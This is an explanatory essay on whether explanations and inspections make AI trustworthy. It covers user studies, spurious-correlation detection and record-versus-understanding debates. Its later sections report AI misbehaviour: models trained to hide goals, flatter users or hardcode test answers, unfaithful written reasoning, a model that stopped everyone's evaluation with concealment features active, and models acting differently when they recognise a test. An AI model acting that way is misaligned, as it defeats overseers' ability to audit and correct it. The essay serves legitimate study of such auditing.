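The result depends even more on which marks count as correct. Kraft and colleagues calculated these scores using marks from the dataset on which they had trained the AI, so anyone who copied the AI would tend to score higher. They also built a second standard by combining the unaided marks of all eight professionals with the original ones. Against this consensus, the average F1 was 0.57 both before and after the professionals reviewed their work with the AI. After the review, they had found more of the real arousals (84 per cent instead of 69), but a smaller share of their marks was correct (44 per cent instead of 51). Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the professionals could not reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its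 wrong ones.

This second comparison combines sessions with and without explanations, so it does not show that explanations in particular failed. The consensus is also weak, since the experts agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. But although the professionals trusted the explained AI more, there is no clear evidence that they used it better.

One of them said the AI's marks were 95 per cent correct and accepted nearly all its suggestions. By the consensus standard, this person's false marks rose from 156 to 236 during review, the most of anyone. Kraft and colleagues describe this as misplaced trust.

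Sessions with explanations also took about twice as long. When people had help from the start, the median was 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without, and in review it was 66 and 38. The instructions accounted for part of the extra time because they required people to engage with the explanations, and people sped up with practice. One participant said that work went much faster with explanations, but that person's review had taken about twice as long with them.

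### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

If reading an explanation takes almost as long as doing the task, a sensible person may skip it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by treating reliance on an AI as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking its answer against the benefit of catching a mistake.

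Suppose a loan officer has to make a yes-or-no decision. She can accept the model's answer, check its explanation, or work out the answer herself in 10 minutes, which we can assume always gets it right. The model is wrong with probability e, and each wrong decision costs her L minutes of work later. If checking takes V minutes and catches a share h of the mistakes, the expected cost of checking is

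V + (1 − h)eL,

while accepting the answer unchecked costs eL. The table takes e as 10 per cent and assumes that she never rejects a right answer.

| What she does | Minutes spent | Mistakes caught | Expected cost if L = 60 | Expected cost if L = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 0 | None | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Checks a quick, revealing explanation | 2 | 90% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Checks a slow, revealing explanation | 8 | 90% | 8.6 | 9.2 |
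| Checks a quick, uninformative explanation | 2 | None | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Does the task herself | 10 | All | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When a mistake wastes 60 minutes of her time, she should read only the quick, revealing explanation. If the model gives either of the others, she does best to accept its answers without reading the explanation, and she misses every mistake. An experimenter would record this as over-reliance, although she has used her time sensibly. When a mistake wastes 120 minutes, the slow explanation is also worth reading.

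Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. An explanation could show the route to the suggested exit, which is much easier to trace than to find. When the mazes were hard, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Explanations that were harder to check helped less, and people relied less on wrong advice when correct answers earned them more. This suggests that some earlier experiments found no benefit because participants had little to gain from reading explanations that were hard to use.

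*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not. For example, a person can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but a list of the words that most influenced an AI's verdict on a review doesn't settle whether the review is genuine.

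Some of the best results in realistic work fit this account. Senoner and colleagues, whose circuit-board figures Truss and colleagues' participants read, studied factory inspectors working with an AI that scored each board for quality. With a heat map of the suspected fault, the inspectors found 93 per cent of the defects instead of 82, and were no slower. The map showed them where to look, and they could see for themselves whether a component was missing, so it did not have to explain fully how the AI worked.

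Easy access to evidence may help in the same way. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people followed links to an AI's sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In their own experiment, participants could open the documents in the same window, and nearly all did. The instructions and the time limit also differed, so convenience may not be the only reason for the increase.

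Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. According to Kraft and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to deliberate. This is consistent with the third experiment on flat prices, in which seeing a model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting it if they had first made their own estimates. But thinking first takes more time, which removes some of the advantage of having advice.

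A credit model is a harder case than a maze or a circuit board. Suppose the explanation is that two missed payments lowered an applicant's score. The officer can catch errors in the data by checking whether those missed payments are in the file, but nothing in the file can settle whether he will default, and she may have to wait up to two years to find out.

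## Can looking inside a model show whether it is trustworthy?

A loan officer has a few minutes for each file, but a specialist hired to inspect the bank's credit model may have weeks. She examines how the model works, rather than individual scores, to judge whether it will meet its contract, including in conditions the test data did not cover. Researchers test such inspections by deliberately building faults into models and seeing whether inspectors find them.

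### The husky and the wolf

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

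The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, which showed which patches of each photograph most influenced the classifier.

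Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards only 3 did. The number who mentioned that it might be using snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

The fall in trust is weak evidence by itself, because the students saw only a bad classifier. Explanations that made people distrust every classifier would have had the same effect. The rise from 12 to 25 is more convincing because the students named the actual fault, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. The fault was also easy to find, since snow is plainly visible, both mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half the students had thought of it before seeing the explanations.

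In another experiment, the researchers compared two classifiers that judged whether a text was about Christianity or atheism. One had learned from newsgroup posts to use accidental clues such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. The researchers had removed many such clues before training the other. The first classifier scored higher on held-out posts (94.0 per cent against 88.6), so the usual test would have favoured it, but it scored lower on religious and atheist web pages (57.3 against 69.0). Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of both side by side and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages.

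### Faults the inspector does not suspect

Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but inspectors do not always know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tied a false cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one of the possible answers. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

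They then confirmed which models were faulty by adding the cue to pictures that lacked it. They counted a model as faulty if this switched its answer to the one tied to the cue more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and every answer.

When the researchers gave the faulty models tagged hand X-rays, saliency maps highlighted the tag. The maps' similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps for the sound models, which did not use the tag, also tended to highlight it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. An inspector who trusted the maps could therefore have rejected a sound model.

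On X-rays without a tag, the maps had nothing to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and sound models on these images and concluded that the maps would not alert an inspector. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ somewhat. But an inspector seldom has a sound version of the same model for comparison, and she could not tell from a difference between two maps that she should look for a hospital tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

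They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
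|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, so the user has to think of the concept first. The results in the table are slightly more favorable to explanations than the paper's title suggests. Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than people who saw no explanation. They were more hesitant about the model but did not reject it.

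*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may help people detect false cues they didn't already know about. The disagreement is partly about how to score an explanation method. A method can produce different explanations for faulty and sound models without helping a person find the fault.

### Why suspicion helps

Suppose the bank's credit model reads scanned application forms, and has learned to mark an applicant as high risk if the form carries a certain branch's stamp. Only 1 form in 200 has the stamp. An inspector who suspects it can pull out some stamped forms and see whether the explanations highlight it. An inspector with no suspicion might look at explanations for 50 forms chosen at random. The chance that even one of them has the stamp is

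1 − (199/200)⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

If a stamped form does turn up, she still has to notice the stamp among everything else the explanation highlights. She also has to realise that the stamp shouldn't matter, which may take knowledge from outside the model, as it did with asthma in the pneumonia project.

The inspector who suspects the stamp can test for it without an explanation, by erasing it from the scans and seeing whether the scores change. Adebayo and colleagues did something similar when they added their cues to find out which models were faulty. Explanations therefore work best on faults that an inspector could have tested for without them. The evidence that they reveal faults nobody had thought of is weaker, though the husky and newsgroup experiments show that it can happen.

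### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

An inspector of a language model may be looking for a hidden aim or habit rather than a false cue in a picture. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, then trained it to conceal this objective and had four teams look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. People can therefore find at least some objectives that a model has been trained to conceal. But three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

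Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language-model agent so that they could run many more trials. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

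Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the inspected model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped the agent on some models and hindered it on others. One that pushed this activity towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

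Tools that look inside a model sometimes made a large difference. For one of the models that expressed scepticism about laws regulating AI, conversation alone exposed the behaviour in 1 run of 16. A tool that lists active internal features raised this to 8 runs, and one that describes internal activity in words raised it to 14. But two of the tools that only generated varied prompts each reached 15.

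The agent also sometimes had the evidence but failed to use it. Some models cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The internal tool picked out features related to the problems' input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. People had the same difficulty with false cues they did not already know about.

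How the developers trained the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Success across tools averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against disclosure. A more capable agent might do better on both. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training.

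### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. An inspector can read it without special tools. It may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it comes first and looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young inferred that the hint had influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged this influence.

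The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 such cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another. It was 79.4 per cent for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, and 35.5 per cent for hints that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A model's size did not reliably predict how much its reasoning left out.

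An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates. According to Young, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Different judges can reach different results on the same text. Young also classified the cases by searching for key phrases, using a panel of three language models for unclear cases. The overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. A passage may mention the professor without making clear that the answer depended on his opinion. Neither rate is a precise measure of how faithful the reasoning is.

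*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to consider the case for answer C, and the steps it then writes do determine its answer. The text would be incomplete because it omits the hint, but each step it describes could still be accurate. An inspector would need to know about the hint to learn whether outside pressure affects the model, but may not need it to check the argument.

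Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions instead. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions and changing the argument to support it each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring its newest models and that developers need auditing methods that go beyond it.

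### Reading words from internal activity

One way around the written text is to look for concepts in the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, a language model represents its progress on the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would affect the numbers at the final layer, from which the model's next word comes. They average this effect over positions in the text and over a thousand passages:

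J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the internal activity h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging over many passages separates a general readiness to use a word from its role in one particular sentence.

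The researchers tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. In one that exploited biases in the scoring used for training, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared. In one prone to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared. These words could give an inspector a hypothesis to test even if the model's output looked harmless.

But the researchers knew what was wrong with both models, and two successes are too few to estimate a detection rate. Gurnee and colleagues also describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it does not pick out most of the model's internal features. An inspector could miss a fault in those features because no suspicious word would appear.

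Developers already use internal inspection in system cards, the reports they publish about tests of new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describes an episode in which a user asked the model to stop one evaluation and it stopped everyone's. It reports that internal features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes. Anthropic was nevertheless "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals.

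In these cases, the analysts were examining actions they already knew about, which is easier than searching for an unknown fault. The results may help developers decide how to correct those actions. Active features by themselves show only an association, in Joshi and colleagues' terms, so "aware" is a strong word for what they show. Developers also still rely on behaviour. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to increased uncertainty following incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

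### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. Let p be this probability, d the detection rate (the chance that she reports a fault if there is one), and a the false-alarm rate (the chance that she reports one if there is none). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault after she reports one is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)a],

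and the probability of a fault after she finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

*AuditBench* provides three detection rates to try. The agent averaged 22.2 per cent on the hardest models. With its best tool, it reached 58.0 per cent across all models and 86.6 per cent on the easiest kind. The false-alarm rates in the table are assumptions, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and there were no sound models on which to measure false alarms.

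| Detection rate | Fault reported, 5% false alarms | Fault reported, 1% false alarms | Nothing found, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | 53% | 85% | 17% |
| 58.0% | 74% | 94% | 10% |
| 86.6% | 81% | 96% | 3% |

With the lowest detection rate, a clean inspection reduces the probability of a fault only from 20 to 17 per cent. A reported fault raises it from 20 to 53 per cent, or to 85 per cent if false alarms are rare. A method that misses most faults can therefore still provide strong evidence against a model when it finds one, but a clean inspection is strong evidence for the model only if the method rarely misses faults.

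The inspector can also test whether a fault she has found is a false alarm. If she thinks a classifier relies on snow, she can add snow to a picture and see whether the answer changes. When she finds nothing, she has no particular suspicion to test in this way. But an untested report of a fault may be very weak evidence that the model has one. The agent in *AuditBench* had to submit ten guesses about every model, so it would have submitted ten about a sound model too.

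Repeating the inspection may not help either. Suppose the detection rate is 58 per cent because each inspection has a 58 per cent chance of catching any given fault. Three independent inspections that find nothing would then reduce the probability of a fault to about 2 per cent. But if the method always catches the same 58 per cent of faults and never the rest, the probability stays at 10 per cent after the second and third inspections.

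A detection rate is itself a test result from a sample of faulty models, and it may not hold for models with other kinds of fault. The gap between 86.6 and 22.2 per cent shows how much the rate can depend on how the fault got into the model. To know how far to trust a clean inspection of its credit model, the bank would need results from the same method on models with the kinds of fault it fears, mixed with sound models, without the inspectors being told which were which.

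## Is a good record enough, or must a model be understood?

If inspecting a credit model is slow and misses many faults, the bank might do better to judge the model by its results. It could run the model on thousands of applications and check the answers without examining how it works. Doctors already judge many medicines this way. But such a record covers only the conditions it was collected in. Some researchers also think people should not make serious decisions with a model that nobody understands.

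### Running a black box at will

Shen argues that a good record is enough. He uses a ladder to rank the kinds of access a person can have to a model, shown here with examples from the bank.

| Level | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she does not know the model exists | An applicant whom nobody has told about the model |
| 1 | See or run the model to a limited extent | An applicant who knows his own score |
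| 2 | Run the model on any input, without seeing inside | An analyst who can submit real or invented applications |
| 3 | Run the model and understand how it works | The developer of a formula with six weights |

A contract concerns only what the model does, and someone at level 2 can measure that by running the model on any cases she likes. She can therefore collect the evidence she needs without level 3. Shen doesn't claim that the model will pass, and he admits that the testing may take enormous effort.

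The argument moves a little too quickly from running a model to judging it. The analyst can get a score for an invented applicant, but she can't find out whether that applicant would repay. Level 2 access is enough to learn what the model does, but to learn whether that keeps the contract she also needs facts about borrowers, which level 3 access wouldn't give her either.

Shen also argues that many real problems require running a model, because understanding it is not enough. Programmers may trust a very short program after reading it, but they test long ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in his code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Shen adds that, according to theorems in logic, some questions about some programs can be answered only by running them. The theorems probably support his argument less than the programming example does,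 because running a program for a week without its stopping doesn't show whether it will ever stop, and a credit model does a fixed number of calculations anyway. Anyone who can see the weights of a small, readable model can also run it, since six weights are few enough to work out a score with a pencil.

Level 2 access can even produce explanations. Durán and Pozzi describe a method by Datta, Sen and Zick that measures how much each input influences a model's output. One model classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income despite his capital gains of $14,000, although only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. The method showed that the main reasons were his marital status, relationship and education, not his country of origin. He could not have learned this from the model's overall accuracy, but finding it out did not require reading the model's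 parameters.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. *Justifiability and AI* notes that people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. Shen describes heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device.

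*The Allure of Simplicity* describes how philosophers use such cases to argue from consistency. They argue that if doctors accept a drug because trials show that it works, they should judge a model by the same standard of evidence. The paper associates this position with Alex John London (2019) and with Durán and Jongsma (2021).

Convincing explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. A doctor who judged the treatments only by whether their mechanism was plausible would have preferred the worse one.

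The history of scurvy shows the opposite risk. Boge and Mosig (2024) retell it in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*. James Lind reported in 1753 that lemons cured sailors of scurvy, after what is often considered the first randomised trial. But the remedy kept failing for reasons nobody understood. Lemon juice stopped working after people boiled it or let it touch copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. Doctors disputed the cure until the discovery of vitamin C in the twentieth century explained the failures.

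Lind's record was good, but a ship's surgeon couldn't have used it to work out which changes in the juice would matter. He could have done so if he had known about vitamin C. Boge and Mosig still think that evidence of a treatment's effect has to come first, because there is no point in explaining an effect that doesn't exist.

Models may be more exposed to such changes than drugs are. Boge and Mosig cite a study by Zech and colleagues of a model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. The model had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, in which pneumonia was more common. That clue raised its accuracy on X-rays from those hospitals but would be useless in a hospital without the machine. Drugs cannot learn such clues, although their trial results don't always carry over to ordinary clinics either, because patients in trials are often healthier.

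Under the consistency argument, a model also needs more than a good test score. A drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the drug. The pneumonia team of the 1990s had tested its models only as predictors, so by the standard that doctors apply to drugs, the models had hardly any record. A trial that let a model decide whom to admit could have exposed the danger to asthmatics, though perhaps only after some had died.

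### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the argument that a good record is enough into computational reliabilism, a theory of when people may believe a computer's output. Reliabilists in philosophy hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. For example, a person with good eyesight who sees a tree in front of her is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows no optics. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of arguments about decision-support systems, summarizes Durán and Jongsma's version of the theory as the claim that a system is trustworthy if it is reliable.

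Since nobody can observe reliability directly, the theory relies on indicators. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds:

- the technical robustness of the system
- its compatibility with computer-based scientific practice
- the social construction of scientific beliefs, meaning roughly how a community of experts comes to accept a result

For the credit model, the first might include scores that stay stable when an applicant's income changes by a dollar. The second might include the use of established statistical methods, and the third the acceptance of its results by independent specialists. These signs of reliability can be misleading. If every specialist had tested the model on the same old loans, their agreement would add little to the first of those tests.

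Durán and Pozzi also argue that the alternative faces a difficulty they call the transparency regress. If a second program explains what the first is doing, people need a reason to believe the explanation. They might use a third program to explain the second, but then they would need a reason to believe the third. They have to stop either at something a person can check or at something they accept on faith.

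This objection applies strongly to explaining a black box with another program, but only weakly to a formula that a person can read directly. Testers face a similar regress when they ask whether a sample is representative, so they also have to stop checking at some point.

Reliability may also not be enough to justify using a system. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. Even if the network were as accurate on other photographs, a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate their right to a fair trial. Understanding the network better would not make this acceptable, so the example suggests that trustworthiness requires more than reliability, but it does not support the view that explanation is what's missing.

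### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. One of her reasons, which Shen quotes, is that an explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because it would then be the same model. If a simple set of rules gives the same answer as a bank's black box for 90 per cent of applicants, it misdescribes the decisions for the other 10 per cent, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in. If the bank used the rules to make its decisions, they would describe every decision correctly.

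There would be little downside to using readable models if they were as accurate as black boxes. Shen accepts that they are not always weaker and can be useful for important tasks such as predicting reoffending. *Stop comparing spells* argues that many medical problems have readable solutions, but that these take more work and a better knowledge of physiology. Researchers short of time and money choose black boxes because they are quicker to train and easier to validate. The article also warns that when black boxes fail, nobody notices until they have done harm.

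Shen, too, concedes several benefits of understanding. The first is that it can take less data, or even none. He argues that a person simulating a model, though slower and less precise than a computer, can bring in vague goals and imagine realistic cases that nobody has recorded. For example, anyone who reads the weights of the flat-price model can foresee an absurd price for a one-bedroom flat with four bathrooms, even if nobody has ever sold one. But a reader has to stop and think about such flats, and seeing the weights did not help participants in those experiments to correct the model.

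Understanding can also help when nobody has stated the contract clearly. A person may see that a model treats applicants unfairly before she can say which definition of fairness it violates. Shen warns against relying on this, because developers should decide what a model must do before they build it. But the pneumonia team did not know it had left anything out until it read the asthma rule.

He thinks understanding a model is most useful for finding its limitations. If a model reasons wrongly about something, people have good grounds to distrust it in every case where that matters. But they may find dozens of places where it reasons correctly and still not know whether it will work.

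Some reasons for wanting an explanation do not depend on trust. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders that refuse credit to identify the main factors behind the decision, and a bank could not satisfy that requirement by showing that its model has an excellent record.

### Baron, Fan and Robertson

In 2025, three philosophers debated in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* whether people can appropriately trust a system that nobody can explain. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that they can. He accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanation, but says that the kinds that suit AI do not.

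Baron expands on this argument in a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). If you trust a friend to look after your cat out of goodwill, he argues, you need some understanding of why she is doing it. Current AI systems have no goodwill, so it would be a mistake to trust them in this way. The kinds of trust he thinks suitable are unquestioning reliance, as in Nguyen's account, and a grant of discretion, as in Nickel's. For these, he thinks good evidence that the system works well over time and in varied circumstances is enough, and people can get that evidence from its outputs.

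He even thinks people may rely on something that is impossible to explain. He imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and discovers that it is very good at recommending recipes she likes. After using it for long enough, she can reasonably expect its next recommendation to be good, although nobody on Earth could say how it works.

Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Fan claims that the opacity of unexplainable systems makes them inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson largely sides with Baron, arguing that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. In Robertson's summary, Baron's claim applies only where people have "a sound inductive basis", meaning good grounds for expecting the future to resemble the past.

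That condition probably matters most. Suppose the device has recommended 500 good dinners and its owner now invites a guest with a nut allergy. The device's record doesn't cover allergies, so she has no sound basis for trusting it with this guest. Knowing how it chose ingredients might help, but so might asking it for fifty nut-free recipes and reading them. When the record does cover the relevant conditions, it is harder to see how opacity makes the device less trustworthy. If trustworthiness is the capacity to do what one is trusted to do, opacity can't remove it, only make it harder to detect.

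Baron allows that explanation makes a system easier to rely on, even if it isn't strictly necessary. He also suggests in the Philosopher's Zone interview that society might be healthier if people refused to rely on complex things they didn't understand, even if this made life less efficient. A government could therefore have political reasons to demand explainable systems, whether or not individuals need explanations to trust them.

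### Models that recognise a test

Judging a model by its record assumes that it will behave in use as it did in testing. A fixed function can still behave differently in tests if the test inputs contain a clue that real inputs lack, so Shen's treatment of a model as a fixed function supports this assumption less than it seems to. For example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced emissions only then. The test results were misleading even though the software always followed the same rules.

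Language models can pick up such clues too. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that models often showed in their written reasoning that they knew they were being evaluated. They also found evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to act covertly. A model may therefore have a low rate of misconduct in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

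A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a record. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves with probability q in any case it takes to be real, and never in a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises a share r of test cases, independently of one another, it passes n of them in a row with probability

[1 − (1 − r)q]ⁿ.

In the table, q is 1 per cent and n is 1,000. The last column assumes that the tester saw a 10 per cent chance, before testing, that the model was faulty, and that a sound model always passes.

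| Test cases recognised (r) | Chance that a faulty model passes all 1,000 | Chance that the model is faulty after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If the model never recognises a test, 1,000 clean results almost rule out the fault. If it recognises 99 tests in 100, the same results barely reduce the probability of the fault. If it recognises every test, more tests of the same kind would provide no evidence about the fault.

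Shen could still reply that a fixed function has to treat a test input and a real one alike if they are exactly the same. The bank can easily make them the same by resubmitting an old application, provided nothing in it, such as the date, reveals the test. This is much harder to do for a model that spends hours reading a company's email, running programs and buying things. Testers would have to imitate the whole company convincingly, or test the model at work, where its mistakes have real consequences. Level 2 access is therefore sufficient in principle, but testers may be unable to use it well enough in practice.

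Someone with level 3 access could try to find the internal activity that marks a case as a test, suppress it, and run the tests again. This would use an understanding of the model to make its test record more reliable. But it would work only if they found the right activity, and people who inspect language models often miss what they are looking for.

### Failures too rare to sample

A model may also pass because its failures are very rare. In the payslip example, 3,000 correct readings in a row made the bank about 95 per cent confident that the model misread fewer than 1 payslip in 1,000. To be equally confident that it misread fewer than 1 in a million, the bank would need about 3 million correct readings in a row. At 20,000 payslips a year, that would take 150 years, and by then both the payslips and the model would have changed.

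An error rate of 1 in a million is lower than anyone needs for reading payslips, but it could be too high for a system that makes millions of decisions a day and can kill someone with a single mistake.

An analyst with level 2 access can invent rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. To see how the credit model treats applicants aged 100, she can submit made-up applications. This lets her test for the failures she thinks of, but it doesn't give her the overall failure rate, because nobody knows how many kinds of case she has overlooked.

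Developers can sometimes do better by building a guarantee into the model. For example, they can restrict the credit model's form so that an extra missed payment never raises anyone's score. They then know this holds for every possible applicant, including those they could never sample. Shen recommends such designs and gives the example of a model with a built-in physics engine, whose decisions are certain to be consistent with the physics the engine describes. Establishing that for an ordinary neural network by testing would be extremely hard.

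He counts facts about a model's design as evidence alongside test results, so his case for relying on a good record already includes some knowledge of how the model works. The developers can get this benefit without understanding the whole model, but the guarantee covers only the property they chose. It doesn't ensure that the bank has recorded the missed payments correctly or that the model weights them sensibly.

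### When no readable model is good enough

Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when a readable model performs about as well as the black box. Shen points out that on many other important tasks, readable models have not achieved the best results. If a black box clearly meets its contract better than a transparent model does, he considers the black box more trustworthy.

Much depends on the word "clearly". Suppose a hospital has to choose between two models for reading 10,000 scans. In tests, the readable model got 15 per cent wrong and the black box 5 per cent. The black box might, however, have learned a clue that is useless at this hospital, in which case it would get 55 per cent wrong. If the hospital thinks there is a probability s of such a fault, it should expect the black box to make

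500 + 5,000s

mistakes, compared with 1,500 for the readable model. The two are equal when s is 20 per cent.

If the hospital puts the risk at 5 per cent, it should expect 750 mistakes from the black box. Choosing the readable model would then mean misreading 750 more scans for the sake of understanding. If the hospital puts the risk at 40 per cent, it should expect 2,500 mistakes from the black box and would make fewer with the readable model. The comparison slightly favours the readable model, because it assumes that someone would notice any similar fault in it. It also counts all mistakes equally and ignores what doctors do with the answers.

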